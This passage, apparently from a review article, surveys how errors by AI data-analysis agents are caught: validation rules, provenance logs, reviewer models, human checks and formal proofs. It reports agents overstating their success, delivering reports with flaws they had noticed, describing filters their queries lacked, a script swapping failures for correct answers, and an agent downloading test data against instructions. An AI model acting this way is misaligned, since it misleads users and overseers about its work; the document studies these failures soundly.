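The rule for a complete list is strict. Let $d$ be the number of different values in the column, ignoring missing ones, $L$ the list that `Probe` returned, and $\tau$ the longest list that RADAR allows. The list is complete only if

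$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = |\mathrm{set}(L)| = d,$$

which means that it has no repeats and as many entries as the column has different values. In a column with more than $\tau$ different town names, RADAR would therefore skip the check, even if the agent had misspelled a town.

RADAR has a similar rule for joins. It rejects a join without a key and prompts the agent either to specify how the rows match or to confirm that every combination is intended. In one benchmark task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. A comparison system called DS-STAR joined them without a key, which paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of $5 \times 5 = 25$ rows, most of them meaningless pairs. On the same task, RADAR rejected a join without a key, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

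When a filtered or joined query returns no rows, the result is suspicious but may be correct, so RADAR adds information about the values and join keys and lets the agent decide. The filter and join rules cover only certain forms of SQL, so an agent could presumably make the same mistakes inside a `Python` operation without triggering them.

### How many silent errors remained

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with six other systems on three benchmarks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. KramaBench has 104 tasks on large, mixed collections of files from six fields, including archaeology and wildfire research. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data cleaning, exploration and machine learning, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data and documents.

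| Benchmark | RADAR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| KramaBench, agent finds the files | 72.3% | 53.2% |
| KramaBench, right files supplied | 74.7% | 58.0% |
| DA-Code | 52.9% | 46.4% |
| DABStep | 52.4% | 32.9% |
| DABStep, 378 hard tasks | 47.1% | 22.8% |
| DABStep, 72 easy tasks | 80.6% | 86.1% |

Human experts scored 76.8% on KramaBench in an earlier study. RADAR also scored higher on KramaBench with two other models, by 73.8% to 61.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 46.0% to 35.9% with the older GPT-4.1-mini. The loss on easy DABStep questions is four tasks, so it could be due to chance. Alternatively, the extra feedback may sometimes lead an agent away from a simple answer that was already right.

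The researchers then audited the runs that scored zero. DS-STAR, which already uses a model to verify its plans repeatedly, had 580 such runs. In 405 of them (70%), it made a silent error, meaning it returned a wrong answer that looked normal. Across all 1,054 tasks, RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 to 289 and runs that delivered nothing from 84 to 24. The audit excluded runs that earned partial credit, which can also contain silent errors.

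Most of the reduction was in errors in transforming the data, such as faulty joins. Among runs that delivered an answer, these errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Transformation errors accounted for about 82 of the total reduction of 116 runs, and selection errors for about 10.

A faulty join often leaves evidence in the tables, such as 25 rows where the inputs had five. If the agent picks the wrong year or the wrong population, every value in its query may still exist, so there is nothing for a rule to reject. RADAR would also accept this query for the national unemployment rate:

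```sql
SELECT AVG(unemployment_rate) FROM regions
```

The table and column exist, and the query has no filter or join to check. The query conflicts only with the user's question, which RADAR leaves the model to interpret.

Yan and colleagues also tested RADAR with each of its two main stages removed. The exploration stage gives the agent relevant rows and passages at the start, with notes on how much of each file they cover. The validation stage includes the checks, the feedback and some automatic repairs.

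| Version | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABStep | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 289 |
| Without exploration | 61.6% | 48.9% | 44.2% | 409 |
| Without validation | 64.6% | 50.6% | 42.2% | 377 |

Removing exploration added more silent errors than removing validation did. This fits Necula's Eurostat results, where a short description of the data prevented many wrong filters. Giving an agent better information before it starts may therefore help at least as much as checking its work afterwards.

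### Rules that use written definitions

Rules can catch more errors of selection if somebody has written down what the terms mean. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes QueryProof, an agent that works from a company's list of defined measures. If the list defines two kinds of revenue and a user asks for "revenue", ordinary software finds both, and the agent asks which one the user wants. The agent declines to answer if the question concerns a period outside the data or names a category missing from a complete list of categories. After running a query, it checks that the query applied the filters and dates that the definition requires.

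These checks rejected none of 140 queries that Lee knew to be correct, so their false-alarm rate on similar queries is probably below about 2%. Passing the checks was weaker evidence that an answer was correct, since 14 of the 86 answers that passed in development were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in a later validation set.

In the final test of 80 tasks, QueryProof returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were correct, but the other 13 were to questions where it should have asked for clarification or declined. Lee used simulated companies and had seen the test questions during development, so the system may do worse on a real company's data.

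A simpler approach is to have the agent list possible problems with the data before it starts. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on data containing known traps. For example, one file on the S&P 500 stores all the companies for a date in a single cell, so a carelessly written program could keep only the first company.

The agent reported about 90% of the relevant problems, up from about 74%. Even if a reported problem remains unsolved, the user knows which assumption to check. Most of the improvement in the agent's scores came from the planning step and from fewer badly formatted submissions. Having the model criticise its work afterwards contributed only about 6%.

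### From a number back to its source

The *provenance* of a number is the record of where it came from. For the national unemployment rate, a useful record might look like this:

```json
{"claim": "national unemployment rate", "value": 0.07,
 "formula": "mean(unemployment_rate)",
 "code": "analysis.py", "code_hash": "51c0...",
 "input": "regions.csv", "input_hash": "a83e..."}
```

A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so it identifies the exact version used. A statistician who read the formula would probably notice the missing weights within seconds.

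The record is more trustworthy if the agent doesn't write it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose harness logs every tool call, with the time, the model, the inputs, and hashes of the files it read or wrote. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. When the agent runs a script, the harness compares the project folder before and after to see what changed.

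Each link between a step and a file has a label. "Observed" means the harness detected the change, "inferred" means a neighbouring step could also have caused it, and "declared" means the only evidence is the model's statement. The log does not yet include installed software versions, which anyone repeating the analysis would need.

Hashes can also reveal outdated results. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits the script for step 2 of an analysis without telling the researcher. Step 8 still uses the data file from the old script, so the final result no longer matches the code. Brueckner and colleagues' harness marks a file as stale when it has changed since a notebook entry cited it.

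### Real numbers attached to the wrong claim

Logs of this kind usually link files to programs. As *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out, they don't link each claim in a report to its evidence. An agent can therefore run a correct analysis, save the results and then copy the wrong result into its report.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 256 numbers from 18 papers that AI agents wrote about open research problems. Of these numbers, 211 were reported results. For 53 of those results, the agent's files did not support the claim. In 47 of these cases, the number appeared in the files but described something else, and in the other six it did not appear in the files at all.

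After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers belonged to something else. Their other figures imply that between a quarter and a third of all results lacked support, so misattributed numbers made up very roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total.

Some agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or credited the new method with the baseline's score. Others presented the result of one run as the average of three.

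However, some of the 47 numbers may have been invented, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match by chance. One paper's multiplier of 1.57, for instance, matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. When the researchers searched the files for numbers they had deliberately altered, 88% matched something.

For the same reason, searching the files for a reported number is almost useless as a check. Such searches accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results files. One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a results file contained the value 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The checker then repeated the comparison for ten nearby values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certified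 the reported value because none of the nearby values matched as well.

The check certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were properly supported. But it certified only about 23% of all results, and most of those it left uncertified were supported too. A number that fails the check needs a closer look, but the failure is not evidence of a mistake.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, found similar mistakes in answers about company filings. They asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. It answered 256. That figure is in the filings, but it counts only the shares held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

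NumTrace checks a number's digits separately from what the number refers to, including the organisation, period and unit. Across three current agents, 68% to 82% of the claims that failed at least one check had the right digits or correct arithmetic but the wrong meaning. The agents could retrieve only a limited number of passages for each question, so some may never have retrieved the right figure.

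A simple way to prevent many of these errors is to have a program insert numbers into the report from a clearly labeled results file, so that the model never retypes them. This would not fix a wrong calculation or a wrong label in the file.

### The stated method and the query that ran

An agent's description of its method can also be wrong. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) describe a user who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. The agent may write that it excluded trial accounts when its query has no such filter. The model generates the description and the query separately, so the two may not match.

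Dutta and Moharir propose an *execution contract*, in which the model lists the tables, join keys, filters, groups and formula its query will use. Software can then check that the query contains each of them. The contract makes the method easier to inspect, but it can contain a wrong definition, for example of revenue.

One study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions from BIRD Mini-Dev with three kinds of prompt. When the model first described its method in ordinary language, 83 of its queries ran, but only 67 of the 100 attempts were consistent with both the description and the final answer.

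The model also gave correct answers from queries that failed the checks. This happened for 11 of 20 correct answers when it wrote SQL directly, 13 of 22 when it described the method first, and 11 of 24 when it wrote a contract. These figures probably overstate the problem. The checker compared each query with a reference query and could reject a valid alternative. An audit that Tomitsuka and colleagues cite found errors in more than half of this benchmark's reference queries.

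A wrong query that happens to return the correct answer can still cause trouble if people reuse it. For example, if a company had no trial accounts last quarter, leaving out the filter that excludes them doesn't change the result. Once the company starts offering free trials, the same query will give a wrong answer without an error message.

### Rerunning the analysis on a clean machine

An agent's final program may rely on a variable that remains in its Python session from a deleted line of code, or on a package that the agent installed but never listed. Rerunning the program in a clean environment with only the supplied data, the code and the listed packages can expose these problems.

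Human researchers' programs often fail to reproduce their original results when rerun. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed packages could still be installed. Only 1,203 ran to the end without an error, and 879 reproduced the original result.

Agents also leave gaps in the record. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues had three coding agents write 300 projects. On average, the programs needed 13.5 times as many packages as the agents had declared. Some of the undeclared packages are probably installed automatically with the declared ones, but a later version of any of them could change a result. The record should therefore list the exact version of every package.

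A rerun can also reveal that a shared package lacks files the original researchers had on their own machines. For *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, a language model that had not worked on the project replayed six tasks in a clean environment. The replay failed at first because the package lacked part of the code's history. After the missing history was added, all 108 runs matched the original scores.

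If the output matches the original byte for byte, the supplied code and data produce the reported result. A small mismatch doesn't always indicate a problem, because computers that split a calculation between processors may add the numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits. Researchers can allow for this by stating in advance how large a difference they will accept.

A matching rerun does not show that the method is right, because the program that averages 10% and 4% will print 7.0 on every computer. Barnes proposes six levels of evidence for research done with agents, and the highest requires independent researchers to rebuild the analysis with several different agents. He warns that even then, the agents may all have introduced the same bug.

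A rerun executes the saved program without asking the agent to write it again. But if the program sends data to a language model, for example to label 50,000 survey answers, the labels may differ in the rerun. Saving the original labels with the data makes the rest of the analysis repeatable.

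## Can a second model or a human reviewer find the mistakes?

A second model can find many of an agent's mistakes when it can check the code and data, but it is much less reliable when it reads only the report. Agents are poor judges of their own work, and they often report a result even after noticing a serious flaw in it. The few studies that have measured how many mistakes people catch in agents' analyses are small.

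### When agents grade themselves

Program-analysis tools search software for faults, for instance by running it on millions of random inputs. They are hard to install, and a badly configured one may run normally without examining the software at all. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) gave agents 35 tasks, each of which was to set up one of seven such tools on an open-source project. Every agent attempted each task three times and reported whether it had succeeded. For one of the three attempts, a researcher reran the agent's setup and compared the output with a reference the team had made by hand.

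| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent: reported | Confirmed | AnalysisAgent: reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% | 77% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% | 94% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 63% | 97% | 94% |

General coding agents such as Mini-SWE-Agent sometimes stopped once a command such as `klee --version` had printed a version number, which shows that the tool KLEE is installed but not that it analysed anything. Others ran the tool on a toy program instead of the real project. The gap between reported and confirmed success was smaller with better models. None of the four models is close to today's best, so a current agent would probably overstate its success less.

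Bouzenia and colleagues built AnalysisAgent for this job. Its average rate of confirmed success was 79%, compared with 37% for Mini-SWE-Agent. It works in four fixed stages: preparing a container, installing the tool, building the project and running the analysis. Ordinary software shortens long logs, keeping the first and last 1,000 characters and any line that matches one of 70 known signs of failure.

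When AnalysisAgent signals that it has finished, a separate call to the same model acts as a judge. The judge receives the commands, recent outputs and locations of the result files, but not the agent's reasoning. It compares the output with an example based on the tool's documentation, and if it rejects the work, the agent has to continue.

The researchers then removed one feature at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2. Confirmed success fell from 89% to 69% without the judge, 60% without the stages and 51% with unshortened logs. The judge added three cents per task but lowered the cost of each confirmed success from about 45 cents to 38.

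However, the judge did not make the agent's reports of success more trustworthy. The agent reported 34 successes with the judge, of which 31 were real, and 27 without it, of which 24 were real, so three reports were false in each case. The gain came from having fewer runs that ended without a report of success. It isn't clear why a final check would have that effect, and each version did every task only once, so part of the gain may be chance.

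### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

Self-review can fail even when the agent's criticism is correct. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of harness and model on 100 research tasks built mostly from published papers. At the end of every run, the agent reviewed its own report. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw but delivered the report without fixing it. In 502 runs, it missed a critical flaw.

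One agent compared ways of forecasting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would use. Its abstract opened by reporting that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had barely learned anything, since it explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that over 60% is typical. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" and asked for a basic comparison that would have taken one line of code. It did not run the comparison or change the abstract.

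Fei and colleagues attribute such cases to a deficit in the models that they call a missing metacognitive loop. They also give a simpler explanation, that nothing in the harness required the agent to act on its review. If so, a harness could reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim, but they didn't test this.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks. A model judge produced the counts, and the researchers compared the judge's labels with human labels on only 50 runs. They also consider these failures harder to label than most. As defined, the category could include flaws that an agent disclosed but couldn't fix with the data it had.

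### Reading the report, reading the trace or running the code

An independent reviewer can find only mistakes that leave evidence in the material they receive. In the unemployment example, a reviewer who sees only the report has no reason to object to 7%. A reviewer who reads the trace can see that the weights are missing, and one who can also run code can add the weights and see how much the answer changes.

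Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured how much the trace helps. They took 50 claims that their research agent had made about classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the altered claims. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of altered claims that the reviewer finds, $R$, with the share of its accusations that are right, $P$:

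$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The model scored 0.97 with the full trace and 0.27 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report.

The trace also has to be easy to search. Reviewers did worse on the disorganised files of an ordinary coding agent. In one case, someone had removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three reviewers missed the change, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

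This test measures whether a reviewer can spot a report that contradicts the trace. If an agent averages the regional rates and accurately reports doing so, there is no contradiction to find. But reviewers of traces can also catch some real mistakes. One of Queen and colleagues' reviewing agents found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark, against its instructions. The researchers repeated the work from an earlier saved state.

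Fei and colleagues found a smaller benefit from access to files. A model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures that experts had marked, while an agent that could open all the files and run code found 80.7%. The agent also followed a detailed checklist and had to redo weak reviews, so the files may not explain the whole improvement.

### 936 studies by AI agents

The largest test of agents reviewing agents is a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so reviewers could check them by running code.

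The agents were good at checking reported numbers against saved files. Their audits recomputed main findings from the saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. This is reassuring about the studies, but an audit that finds no errors can't show how many errors it would have caught if there had been any.

Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". When it read the code of three submissions, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

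Another editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). Reviewers' severity ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but running the test is far more informative.

Interpretation was the agents' weakest area. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. Rerunning the code would not reveal this mistake, because that checks only the numbers, which are correct.

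### When experts disagree about the method

A model's judgment of statistical methods is harder to measure, because experts often disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics assessed 40 analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Their agreement was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

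An AI reviewer matched the majority of the three on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). A reviewer that approved every analysis would have matched it on 31 (78%), because the majority found no major errors in that many. The result is therefore weak evidence that the AI reviewer can pick out the flawed analyses.

Models sometimes notice problems that human reviewers overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Some of them commented that only an AI reviewer had noticed a missing statistical analysis or a problem with how the authors had filled in missing data. One remarked that an AI reviewer had overestimated the age of the people studied. These individual comments don't show how often AI reviewers catch overlooked problems or make mistakes of their own.

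### How many wrong analyses get through

Let $w$ be the share of analyses that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of sound analyses that it wrongly flags. Among the analyses that pass, the share that is still wrong is

$$\frac{w(1-c)}{w(1-c)+(1-w)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 30% of analyses are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of 100 analyses, 6 wrong ones and 63 correct ones pass, so 8.7% of those that pass are wrong. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the agent and catches only 40% of the wrong analyses, 18 wrong ones pass, and the share rises to 22%.

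The text-only reviewers in the 936-study experiment caught 69% of the faulty drafts but also objected to 63% of the corrected ones. Because they objected to so many sound drafts, their high catch rate would help little. At those rates, they would reject nearly two-thirds of all analyses, and 26% of those that passed would still be wrong, compared with 30% before review. Both rates come from only 16 drafts, and the corrected versions were unusually likely to draw the same objection as the faulty ones, so reviewers may do better on ordinary work.

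A second reviewer with the original 80% and 10% rates would cut the share of wrong analyses from 8.7% to 2.1% if the two made their mistakes independently. If the second missed everything the first missed but wrongly flagged a different set of sound analyses, the share would rise to 9.6%.

A reviewer with different weaknesses is therefore a sensible choice, but using a different model may not be enough, since models from different companies share many mistakes. When Bouzenia and colleagues replaced the DeepSeek judge with Gemini, confirmed success fell from 89% to 80%. The difference is only three tasks, so it doesn't show that the same model is a better judge. As with writing tests, giving the reviewer the question and the data without the agent's explanation may help more.

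### What people catch

Queen and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests of human reviewers. They planted errors in a paper written by DiscoveryAgent and gave eight participants an hour to find them. The four participants who had only the paper and code found one planted error in total. The four who also had the saved records and an agent to search them found an average of 3.5 each.

The size of that difference is very uncertain because the study had only eight participants and was run by the system's own makers. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the records and how much from the agent. Of the 33 problems the assisted group reported, 19 matched no planted error, and these could be false alarms or real flaws that nobody had planted. Still, the unassisted group's result suggests that people who are given the code may not be able to check it in an hour.

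Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science on their own images of tissue for about an hour. All ten checked the work by looking at the images, and all said they would not trust a result based on an explanation and code alone. Getting a suitable view could be slow, and one participant needed 24 minutes of repairs before a script opened the results in a familiar image viewer.

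That participant then looked at some unusually large cells and decided, "Okay, these are just big cells," but the agent had outlined the cells with a method that didn't suit the tissue. An expert can examine the right evidence closely and still find an innocent explanation for the agent's mistake. Claude Science also includes an AI reviewer, but participants only glanced at its checks in 13 of the 18 cases where they consulted them. The study did not measure how many errors people caught.

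Neither study tested whether a fluent report makes people less careful, though the biologists said the agent's explanations increased their trust. Hugie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They also cite research on 28 pathology experts, who gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it agreed with their own initial error. Both findings suggest that a polished report could make readers less careful, but neither experiment involved an agent's data analysis.

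### The price of checking

Review by a model is very cheap. In the 936-study experiment, the agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each, though these were often text-only reviews, which are unreliable. Reviewers that run code cost more, but even repeating a whole analysis may be affordable, since a run on Terminal-Bench-Science costs about $24.

People's time is the larger constraint. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents spent weeks producing notes, draft papers and proofs in theoretical fields, and the researchers estimated that reviewing everything would take them months. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes a similar estimate for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. If an expert reviews every output, checking takes roughly 28% as long as doing the job, which limits the speed-up to 3.6 times for GPT-5 and even for a perfect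 model. When experts also redo the failures, the estimated speed-up from GPT-5 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times, though newer models should need fewer repairs.

Lijo also works out how long a careful person should spend checking. Suppose a reviewer who is looking for a mistake takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$. If a missed mistake costs $C$ minutes later and a caught one costs $r$ minutes to repair, the best checking time for work with error rate $q$ is

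$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q(C-r)}{\kappa},$$

or zero if this is negative. Take $\kappa = 5$, $r = 10$ and $C = 600$, so that a missed mistake wastes ten hours. If 30% of analyses are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on each, and 0.85% of all analyses would then contain a missed mistake.

A reviewer who believes that only 3% of analyses are wrong would stop after about 6 minutes and miss ten times as many mistakes. Stopping early saves 12 minutes per analysis but loses about 45 minutes later. The formula holds only if more time eventually reveals any mistake, but a reviewer may never find one they don't know to look for.

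Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer, which checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but it suggests that a reviewer's instructions shouldn't mention how accurate the model being checked is reputed to be.

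By the same calculation, checking is worthwhile unless fewer than 0.85% of analyses are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 analyses of the same kind and find no mistakes. Few users will do this for a one-off question, so a person should at least check the choices that a rerun can't settle, such as which population the data cover and which quantity the user wanted.

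## When can generated code be proved correct?

Models can now prove that some programs do what a written specification requires on every input it covers, not just the tested ones. In data analysis, such proofs suit reusable code like file readers and table joins. But a proof can't establish that the specification itself is right, and models often write specifications that are too weak to rule out wrong programs.

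### A program with its proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In the full version of this task, described in *AlgoVeri* (2026), a model writes the program, a specification in formal logic, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Ordinary software then checks the proof.

Here is an example in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. It calculates the number of unemployed people from each region's labour force `n` and unemployment rate `r`.

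```dafny
function Dot(n: seq<real>, r: seq<real>, k: nat): real
  requires |n| == |r| && k <= |n|
{ if k == 0 then 0.0 else Dot(n, r, k-1) + n[k-1] * r[k-1] }

method Unemployed(n: seq<real>, r: seq<real>) returns (total: real)
  requires |n| == |r|
  ensures total == Dot(n, r, |n|)
{
  total := 0.0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |n|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |n|
    invariant total == Dot(n, r, i)
  { total := total + n[i] * r[i]; i := i + 1; }
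}
```

`Dot` defines the sum of labour force times rate over the first `k` regions. In the method below it, the `requires` line gives the condition on the inputs (the two lists must have the same length), and the `ensures` line gives the condition on the result. These two lines and the definition of `Dot` are the specification.

The two `invariant` lines are the part of the proof that somebody has to write. An invariant is a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. Before the first pass, `i` and `total` are both 0, and so is the sum over no regions. If the second invariant holds before a pass, the pass adds one more term to both sides:

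$$\text{total} + n_i r_i = \sum_{j<i} n_j r_j + n_i r_i = \sum_{j<i+1} n_j r_j.$$

The invariant therefore also holds before the next pass. The loop stops when `i` equals the number of regions, and at that point the invariant is the same statement as the `ensures` line. The argument works for any number of regions.

Dafny fills in these steps by translating the program into logical formulas and passing them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the model writes more of the proof itself, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. According to *AlgoVeri*, the main obstacle is syntax in Dafny and Verus, and finding a proof in Lean.

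### What the checker's complaints tell the model

Suppose a model leaves out the second invariant. The program still calculates the right total, but Dafny reports that it can't prove the `ensures` line, so the model adds the missing invariant and tries again. If the model instead makes the real mistake of starting the loop at `i := 1`, which skips the first region, Dafny reports that the invariant fails before the first pass.

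*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) automates this process with a system that writes a program and its invariants, runs the checker and revises both. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that proof is one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid step and makes the model retry.

An accepted proof covers every input, while a passed test shows only that the program gave an acceptable result on one. A proof checker's error message can also be more specific than a crash, because it identifies the statement that the checker couldn't prove. But it is more ambiguous than a failed test, because the program may be wrong, or it may be right and need a better proof, as with the missing invariant. Solvers can also stop without showing what was missing, whereas Lean displays what remains to be proved.

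### Scores on verified code

Benchmarks of verified code differ in how much the model has to write. *P$^{3}$* (2026) compares eight of them and separates those that supply the specification and the program, as DafnyBench does, from those that supply only a description in English. *VeriContest* (2026), which has 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, tests models on writing the specification, the program and the proof, both separately and together.

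| Benchmark | What the model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof | 92.7% |
| VeriContest | Program | 97.5% |
| VeriContest | Specification | 57.2% |
| VeriContest | Proof | 13.8% |
| VeriContest | All three | 6.8% |

Breen and colleagues' system, which can revise its work after each reported error, produced the DafnyBench result. The VeriContest scores come from ten models without that system, on different problems and in a different language, so the gap between 92.7% and 13.8% can't be attributed to revision alone.

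The VeriContest scores date from May 2026, and later projects suggest that agents can now prove more than those scores indicate, given enough time and attempts. The specification score may be more worrying, because no checker flags a specification that has the wrong meaning.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and the kernel of the Rocq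 proof system checked it.

For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML data files. It patched some programs before proving them safe.

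The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only to programs that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover faulty hardware or other ways of calling the same library. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove safe, so the 123 libraries don't represent a 100% success rate.

Anthropic's work took a few weeks, far less than earlier verification. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). But the seL4 proof established that the code does everything its specification says, a much stronger claim than not crashing. A program that always prints 7% as the unemployment rate would pass a check for crashes, even when the rate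 is wrong.

Claude also proved stronger properties of some programs. For example, it proved that an interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, follows a formal description of how standard Python behaves. Only testing could show whether the description itself was accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both versions of Python. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

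*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes agents that went well beyond ruling out crashes. They proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, such as the secrecy of the exchange that sets up a conversation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. Those proofs rest on specifications and a model of the processor that people have to trust, and these take up about 26,000 lines, which is 0.4% of the total but still a lot to read carefully.

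### Specifications that allow wrong programs

Suppose somebody specifies a sorting program by requiring that the output be in order:

$$\text{out}_i \le \text{out}_j \quad \text{whenever } i < j.$$

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. To rule out this useless program, the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

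A sorting specification can still leave the order of some records open. If two appointments have the same date, the specification allows either order. Cui and Alexander linked differences between agents' estimates partly to how programs ordered tied records, so two programs proved to meet the specification could still produce different results.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified but Vacuous* that an accepted proof can establish very little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny programs and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for the 164 problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, which states what must be true of a program's result, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% had an `ensures` line that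 used a definition from a separate specification.

The model was copying the example in its prompt, which had no `ensures` line either. The 1.9% figure also excludes specifications written out in full within the program, which can be good. The 94.7% figure is therefore better evidence of the problem.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. Among the programs it fully verified on two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% still failed hidden tests. Faulty translation or faulty tests may explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are also a likely cause. For example, a specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would meet that specification.

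Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests in one of the two sets, only 40.7% passed a stricter set of checks, including one for whether the specification rejects known wrong answers. Many programs were apparently correct even though their specifications would have allowed incorrect ones. An analyst can use the same method with little effort by testing a specification against a few wrong answers before anyone writes a proof.

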